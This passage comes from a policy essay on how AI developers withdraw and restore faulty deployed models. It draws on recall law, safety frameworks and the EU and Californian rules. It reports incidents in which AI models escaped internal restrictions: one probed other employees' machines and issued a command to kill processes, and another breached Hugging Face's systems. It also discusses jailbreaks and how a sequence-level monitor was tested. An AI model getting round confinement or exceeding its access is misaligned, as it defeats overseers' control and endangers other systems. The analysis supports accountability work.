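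The rule should also measure the average number of severe outputs per hour over days. If a single hour with fewer than three severe outputs were enough to pass, a model that still averaged nine per hour would have a 65% chance of passing at some point in a week, and one that averaged five would have a 96% chance of passing within a day. Averaging over 24 hours is much stricter, since a model with a true average of four would measure below three only about 0.4% of the time. Averaging over several days is better still, because traffic differs between weekdays and weekends, and attackers need time to look for a way around the repair.

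A withdrawn model has no ordinary traffic to measure, so the developer can replay old requests, then return the model to a small share of users and monitor it. At 10% of normal traffic, the model takes ten days to receive as many requests as the full service handles in one. The developer also has to lower the withdrawal limit in proportion to traffic. If the limit stayed at ten incidents an hour, a tenth of the users would almost never reach it, even if the fault were still there.

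The limit on severe outputs for restoring service can also be set too low. If the model averaged two an hour before the fault, requiring fewer than two would block a fully repaired version about half the time.

Another reason for a stricter standard, besides chance, is that the developer knows this version has already failed and that the tests before release missed the fault. Suppose those tests catch 90% of faulty versions and pass every sound one. If 5% of new versions are faulty, a version that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being faulty. If 40% of hurried repairs are faulty, a repaired version that passes the same tests has about a 6% chance of being faulty. Passing a second, independent test of equal quality would reduce that to 0.7%.

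O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model known to be capable of causing a catastrophe. They would have the developer test the repair extensively, ideally with outside auditors and red teams (testers who attack the model), and retire the model if no robust repair exists. In their scenario of agents used for political destabilisation, the company lifts its limit on prompts only after several months. Such a wait would be hard to justify for a chatbot that flatters people, since users would spend those months with a fallback that has its own faults.

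### What "adequate" means

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme with two thresholds. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development, and other developers pause related work once they hear of the result. The developers analyse the capability, put safety precautions in place, and resume only after reaching a second, stricter threshold. A cautious company loses less by pausing because its rivals pause too.

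The main criticism is that the scheme doesn't define "adequate" precautions for any particular capability. Developers know that the standard for resuming is higher, but without a definition they can't tell whether they have met it.

Companies' own safety frameworks have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's report on its members' frameworks distinguishes thresholds for dangerous capabilities from thresholds for acceptable training or deployment. The second kind would govern a model's return to service, but these thresholds are loosely worded. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Microsoft asks whether its measures "effectively reduce" potential harms. Meta promises to pause development until it has identified "adequate mitigations". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Meta's pausing policy at 50% and noted that it doesn't cover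 withdrawing a model already in use, probably because Meta had published its models' weights.

Amazon's wording is a little more useful because it gives an example of success, in which malicious actors can't reliably get the model to use the dangerous capability. A developer could test for this by, for example, giving two outside teams 100 hours each and full details of the original jailbreak, and restoring the model only if neither team obtained usable instructions. Testers would also have to try variants of the jailbreak, since a repair such as Fable 5's new classifier may stop one technique but not a similar one.

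Companies have some reason to avoid fixed numbers. The Forum points out that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that the numerical ones often rest on expert opinion. A figure written two years before a fault appears may be irrelevant to it. But a developer could wait until it understands the fault, then publish the pass mark before it tests the repair. The pass mark would suit the fault, and nobody could lower it after seeing a disappointing result.

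The developer must also decide what to compare the repaired model with. The Forum describes a choice between a fixed historical standard and the risk that a model adds to a world that already contains other models. Under the second approach, as with the CJS scale, a rival's careless release lowers the standard for everyone. The Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", but recognises that a fixed standard could hold back a careful company while others go ahead. The fixed standard seems better for restoration, because pointing to rivals is a weaker justification for returning a model the company has already judged too dangerous to leave in service than for releasing a new one.

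### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the company's decision that year to restore access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got round restrictions meant to confine it, in ways that existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, changed both the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited internal access. The company gave no exact dates for the pause or the restoration.

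The main new safeguard is a monitor that reviews the model's actions as a series, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The person who most wants the task finished therefore decides whether to restart the session. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks and built new tests from the failures it had observed.

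To check the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. It didn't publish the number of cases, the share caught or any pass mark. The number of cases matters because if there were 20 and no serious action got through, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as for the timed exercises. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, and when it behaves well, the replay doesn't test whether the monitor would have stopped the misbehaviour.

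The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the misses, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI may have rated these misses by the slight damage they did. A rating based on what the model attempted could reasonably be higher.

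OpenAI wrote that "we concluded" that limited access could be restored, but it didn't name the person or committee that decided, or say whether anyone independent of the team that built the safeguards had reviewed the evidence. It observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access. That is encouraging, although some circumventions would be found only if the new monitor detected them.

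The standard for restoring service can reasonably be lower for a small group of monitored employees than for the public, and OpenAI stopped the model before many people were using it. It also disclosed far more than it had to, but its account gives outsiders almost no basis for predicting when it would restore a public model after a similar failure.

### How the FDA ends a recall

A company that recalls a food or drug in the United States can't formally end the recall on its own. It first has to find out whether the recall worked by running *effectiveness checks*, which means contacting businesses or people who received the product to verify that they heard about the recall and acted on it. Under 21 CFR 7.42, as reproduced by FindLaw, the recall strategy sets how many recipients to contact: all of them (level A), more than 10% but not all (level B), 10% (level C), 2% (level D) or none (level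 E).

Checking a sample of recipients can show whether most have acted, but it is likely to miss the last one that hasn't. If a developer supplies a model to 50 partner companies and one keeps serving the faulty version, a check of five partners will miss it nine times out of ten. AI developers should therefore check every partner, the equivalent of level A. This takes little work because they have few partners and can search their own traffic records automatically.

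According to FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), the agency's staff or contractors carry out audit checks in addition to the company's own checks, mainly for recalls in the two more serious classes, and prefer visits to telephone calls. If they find that a recall isn't working, the agency can press the company to send further notices, and it can also warn the public or have the product seized. The FDA also asks the company for status reports, usually every two to four weeks. eCFR's *Recall status reports* lists what they should contain, including how many recipients have responded, how many haven't, and the results of the effectiveness checks. A developer could use much the same list for its rollback record.

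The manual calls a recall "completed" when the company has recovered or corrected all the product it reasonably can. The recall is "terminated", or formally ended, only when the FDA determines that the company has made all reasonable efforts and that it is reasonable to assume the product is gone or corrected. FindLaw's *Termination of a recall* adds that a company may request this decision, but must send its latest status report and describe what happened to the product. For Class I recalls, the local FDA office also needs the agreement of the agency's specialist centre for that kind of product.

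Under a similar rule, a reviewer could have asked Anthropic for the status of each platform before the company announced in September 2025 that it saw no ongoing issues with Claude.

Ending a recall doesn't settle whether a repaired product is fit for sale. A company that wants to recondition recalled goods should send the FDA a written proposal, which specialists at the agency review. An AI developer could likewise ask an outside auditor to confirm separately that no user still gets the faulty version and that the repaired version meets the published standard for its return. The FDA aims to end a recall within three months of its completion, which would be much too slow for a chatbot. An auditor with access to the traffic records might confirm the rollback within a day. Approving the repair would take longer, because the model has to run for several days before anyone can tell whether its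 rate of severe outputs has fallen.

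## What developers have promised and what the law requires of them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. These mostly set rules for releasing a model, and none of those compared below sets a deadline for returning users to an earlier version.

### Promises about release and promises about rollback

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers and listed nine elements that most of them share. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The list does not include withdrawing a model that people already use.

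A promise about releasing a model doesn't automatically cover what happens after release. Suppose a company promises not to deploy a model unless its safeguards against pathogen misuse are adequate. It tests them, finds them adequate and releases the model. Six weeks later, someone posts a jailbreak that defeats them. A strict reader would say the company must stop offering the model because its safeguards are no longer adequate. The company's lawyer would reply that the promise covered only the decision to release, which the company made properly on the evidence it had. Both readings are reasonable, so companies need a separate clause to commit to a rollback.

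The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's separate promise about jailbreaks, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and xAI. "Not stated" means that the document doesn't specify the item for a model already in service, though it may do so for releases.

| Document | Trigger | Initiation deadline | Completion deadline | Decision authority | Outside check |
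|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy (July 2026) | Not stated; would "strongly consider pausing" deployment | Not stated | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of some risk reports; yearly review of procedure |
| Anthropic, jailbreak promise (2026) | The most severe jailbreaks | "Immediately" after "confirmation of severity" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
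| OpenAI, governance framework (May 2026) | A safety incident; action "if necessary" | Not stated | Not stated | "Response teams" | Not stated, apart from reports the law requires |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; a corporate governance body approves releases | Not stated |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Not stated; a "major incident" leads to a revised report | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; the Chief AI Officer oversees releases | Not stated |
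| xAI (August 2025) | Leaving the system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

xAI's framework comes closest to a general trigger. The company describes a temporary full shutdown as a step it could take until it has a more targeted response. That would be a withdrawal, and xAI gives no measure of how much likelier a catastrophe must become. The framework also opens, in a passage that METR quotes, by describing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which commits it to very little.

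The deadlines in Anthropic's policy are for documents. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. When a report goes to outside reviewers, they receive it within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The company also has 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

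Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as its risk reports describe them, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It could therefore weaken a safeguard and still keep its promise by mentioning the change in a later report, perhaps six months afterwards, which would be far too late to help with a fault that lasts a few days. Under the policy, Anthropic should also make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

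Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve the risk report. This is a sensible safeguard for a decision that takes weeks, but it gives an engineer on the night shift no instructions for handling an urgent problem.

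OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs how it prepares for severe risks, and its newer governance framework, published on 28 May 2026, covers specific legal duties. The governance framework's incident section refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how staff judge severity and whom they notify. The governance framework gives no deadline for a rollback, though the plan may. The only deadlines in the incident section are the legal deadlines for reporting.

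One clause in OpenAI's framework could easily become a rollback trigger. Before deploying each covered model, the company is meant to write down why it considers the risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". If OpenAI published those conditions and promised to restore the previous version within a day of discovering that one had been met, it would have most of a rollback commitment.

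Meta's framework contains figures that could serve as rollback triggers. In an example for models that could contribute to biological weapons, Meta requires at least 80% refusals or safe answers on a set of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when testers use typical attacks, for external release. If a new jailbreak later reduced the rate under attack to 10%, the framework would call for monitoring but no particular response. Meta could commit to restoring the previous version whenever a released model falls below its release standard. It would probably want to raise the 40% figure first, since a model can fail on 60% of attacks and still pass.

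If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking exercises in any category, with up to ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it as high-risk and doesn't deploy it until harder tests are complete. If Meta applied the same rule to jailbreak reports, nobody could put off acting on a report by testing slowly.

Its division of authority is less clear. One passage allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. This hardly matters before a launch, when both are available, but in an emergency staff would need to know whether the director alone could order a withdrawal.

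### Legal deadlines for reporting and for stopping the harm

The clearest legal duty to stop harm from a deployed AI system is in Article 20 of the EU's AI Act. If the provider of a high-risk system considers, or has reason to consider, that the system doesn't comply with the act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Because having reason to consider this is enough, a company can't put off the duty by leaving reports unread. Restoring an earlier version that complies would presumably count as a correction.

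However, the article covers only high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls, and systems built into certain regulated products. A general chatbot usually isn't one. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

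Article 73 covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so it too depends on those postponed rules. A provider must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The provider must then investigate without delay, and the investigation includes corrective action. The national authority has seven days from the report to take its own measures.

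The same article forbids a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could obscure the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. A rollback needn't conflict with this, because engineers can take a version out of service and keep an exact copy. But a company could destroy evidence if it overwrites the faulty version or lets that version's traffic records expire, so a commitment should require staff to preserve both.

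If a large general-purpose model, such as one behind ChatGPT or Claude, poses systemic risk, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The article has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. Article 55 itself sets no deadline for carrying out the corrective measures.

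The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, adds some detail. Signatories agree to report a model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. They also agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its systemic risks stop being acceptable. According to the passage quoted by METR, they must define measurable tiers of risk. The code therefore has a possible trigger and an action, but no deadline for completing the action. METR (2025) has written a template framework based on the code, and a company could set a deadline in its section on readiness for serious incidents.

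Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as quoted by METR. Anthropic, which supported the law, notes that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and face monetary penalties if they don't follow their frameworks. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical incidents, but the law lets the company decide what that response is, so a developer could comply by promising to act "if necessary".

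New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting limit to 72 hours.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Deadline for stopping the harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Immediately, if the system presents a risk | Immediately, with no number of hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | Corrective action after the report, with no fixed limit |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | None |
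| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | None; withdrawal "as necessary" |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | None |

Every numerical limit in the table that binds a developer concerns reporting, and these limits apply to few events. Jefferson Public Radio summarises California's definition of catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The flattering version of GPT-4o and Claude's stray characters probably wouldn't have qualified. Even if GPT-4o had qualified but posed no imminent danger, OpenAI would have completed its rollback about ten days before the report was due.

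The expert panel that advised Governor Newsom wants to cut California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of incidents that developers must report. If the company did nothing, the invented chatbot with 1,000 harmful conversations a day would have 15,000 of them before the current deadline and 2,000 before the proposed one. The shorter deadline would not by itself prevent the other 13,000, because a company can report a fault and leave the chatbot running. But the panel also wants state officials to be able to order a shutdown, and they can't do that until they know about the danger.

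A 48-hour report will contain more mistakes than one written after two weeks. Anthropic needed much longer than 48 hours to work out that three separate faults were affecting Claude, so an early report would have described the symptoms and perhaps guessed wrongly at the cause. California could require a short first notice and a fuller account later, as the EU does for banks. A regulator can often decide whether people are in danger without knowing the cause.

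### Whether vague wording is the real weakness

Some rules in regulated industries are less exact than critics often suggest when they contrast them with AI companies' vague promises. US nuclear rules require operators to take some actions "immediately", the EU's duty to correct high-risk AI uses the same word, and the rule that Knight Capital broke doesn't specify who must disconnect a faulty trading system. American car makers must report a defect within a fixed time but have no comparable deadline for getting every dangerous car off the road. Anthropic's promise to "immediately begin" mitigations uses similar language about timing.

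The main difference lies in what happens if a company's idea of "immediately" turns out to be three days.

| What stands behind the words | US nuclear plants | US brokers | Frontier AI developers in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | A licence that the regulator can suspend | Registration with the SEC | None needed to release a model |
| Inspection | Government inspectors based at each plant | Examinations by regulators | No general inspection of deployed models |
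| Records | Dated results of tests at fixed intervals | Written controls and a yearly review | A published framework and incident reports |
| Sanctions | Shutdown, fines, loss of the licence | Fines, suspension; Knight paid $12 million | Up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 |

A nuclear inspector can compare when a pump failed with when the crew responded, and can ask the shift supervisor to explain the gap. Over many such conversations, operators and the regulator come to share a sense of how much delay "immediately" allows. Anthropic's jailbreak promise has no such history. If the company took three days to confirm how severe a jailbreak was, outsiders might never learn when the first report came in.

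The most demanding parts of SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. If a rollback would cost such a company $5 million in lost sales, breaking its promise would leave it $4 million better off, even if the state were certain to find out and impose one maximum fine. That calculation could change if the state counted each day as a separate violation, or if the company faced lawsuits. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A large judgment would probably worry developers more than the fines do.

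The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, far more than almost any rollback would cost. But the Commission must first show that the company breached the rules. Because the rules set no deadline for withdrawal, a company that has reported its incidents on time may not have breached them.

California is beginning to set up the missing inspection. Newsom has sped up laws that create a register of AI auditors and set standards for them. The panel would also have the state license auditors and revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. It would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know how long a company held a report before acting on it.

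The claim that AI promises fall short is therefore right, but wording is only part of the reason. Several of the frameworks contain no duty to withdraw a model at all, and more precise wording about timing wouldn't create one. Where a duty exists, exact wording matters more for AI companies than for nuclear plants because enforcement is weak. An inspector with access to the control room can judge whether a plant acted "immediately", but a journalist or customer who has only a published sentence and a few dates needs a specific deadline to check whether the company met it.

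If a state can fine a company for breaking its published framework, the company has a reason to publish a vaguer one. Companies can also choose which document to put a promise in. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which covers how it responds to incidents, and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. OpenAI similarly keeps its governance framework separate from its *Preparedness Framework*. A rollback deadline would probably be enforceable in California if it were in the compliance document, but might not be if it were in the voluntary one. The law could remove the incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to state a deadline and letting the developer choose its length.

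### The argument over Anthropic's third version

Until February 2026, Anthropic had something close to a rollback commitment. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, once a model's abilities passed certain thresholds. If the company couldn't put them in place at once, it would use interim measures. If those weren't enough, it would take the model out of service and replace it with one below the threshold. The clause set no fixed deadline.

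GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level, and that its policy retained this commitment through version 2.2. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and the current version has no clause about replacing a deployed model. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment mainly if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or has strong evidence that all of them have strong safety measures. These promises cover only models that could largely automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

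Anthropic's main reason is that no developer controls the total risk alone. If a careful company pauses while others continue, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

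Anthropic also argues that detailed promises become outdated. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls that future models would need, and it now calls such lists "overly rigid". Its changelog supports this argument. The first version required a comprehensive assessment every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had made teams run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough testing. It also removed a fixed sixfold safety buffer because nobody could confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards because it decided that the level of ability it had specified didn't justify them.

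A badly chosen rollback trigger could do similar damage. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 to withdraw any model that passed its replication threshold, it might later have had to remove a model it no longer considered dangerous. Staff would have spent their time arguing about the threshold instead of examining a more serious fault.

These arguments are weaker for rollbacks than for pauses in development. A company that stops training for six months may fall a generation behind. If it instead puts users back on last month's model for three days, it might lose some customers to rivals, but it keeps its research, its staff and the new model's weights. A rollback commitment also doesn't have to predict the abilities of models that don't exist yet. The company can write it for one release, when it knows the current model, the previous one and how long the last practice rollback took. The flexibility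 argument is strongest for triggers, because new kinds of fault keep appearing. It is weakest for deadlines and authority, because a rule such as "the engineer on duty may order a rollback" will probably be as usable in two years as it is now.

Vague wording was also a problem before version 3. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that the ASL-3 deployment measures, which included "rapid remediation", described high-level outcomes without "actionable and measurable protocols". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's reaction to the 2025 revision, similarly concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance.

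Other critics object mainly to developers' control over the wording of their own commitments. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued in 2025 that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises when it released Claude Opus 4. The promise concerned ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. Anthropic's changelog for March 2025 records its decision to stop promising to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic's version history page hadn't explicitly highlighted the change to the ASL-4 commitment, but that a marked-up document linked from that page discussed it.

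Meta changed its promise more openly. Its first framework prescribed "Stop" for a model at the critical risk level and "Do not release" for a high-risk model. In April 2026 Meta replaced these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", and listed both changes in its changelog. The new version still requires Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower before deployment, so the practical difference may be small. But it is much harder for a journalist to tell whether a company's mitigations are sufficient than whether it has stopped.

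In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune that the model seemed to meet the definition of critical cyber capability in OpenAI's framework (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). The framework required safeguards at that level before development could continue. The founder of the Midas Project agreed, based on a "plain reading". On 18 August, 24 days after Fortune's article, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

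This case can support arguments both for and against revising the framework after the incident. OpenAI had last updated it sixteen months earlier, and a company would reasonably be expected to learn from such an incident. OpenAI also announced several changes to its safety practices, so the new text could turn out stricter. But a company that rewrites its rules soon after critics accuse it of breaking them is judging its own conduct, even if it does so fairly. Outsiders need the old text to stay in force long enough for someone to establish whether the company complied with it.

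Anthropic can change its policy quickly, with no notice period. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, and some made the policy stricter, such as one in April that let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports. In July Anthropic loosened another rule, and it must now show fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with regular clearance.

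SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to drop a legally required commitment quietly, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic cites as a merit of the law that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments when competition intensifies, though the law doesn't stop them from doing so publicly. Anthropic prefers rules that bind every major developer. Its proposed legislation (Anthropic, 2026) would cover companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a law would largely address the worry about reckless rivals, but until one passes, that worry gives each company a reason to promise less.

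A developer could answer much of the criticism now, and keep the right to revise its policy, by applying the rollback terms in force on a model's release day until that model is retired. It could tighten those terms at any time and write entirely different ones for its next model, but it couldn't loosen the released model's terms after a fault had appeared. Engineers would have to keep track of several sets of terms, and a badly drafted clause would stay in force for a while. But models don't last long. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, so most users would have moved on from a model with a bad clause within about fifteen months.
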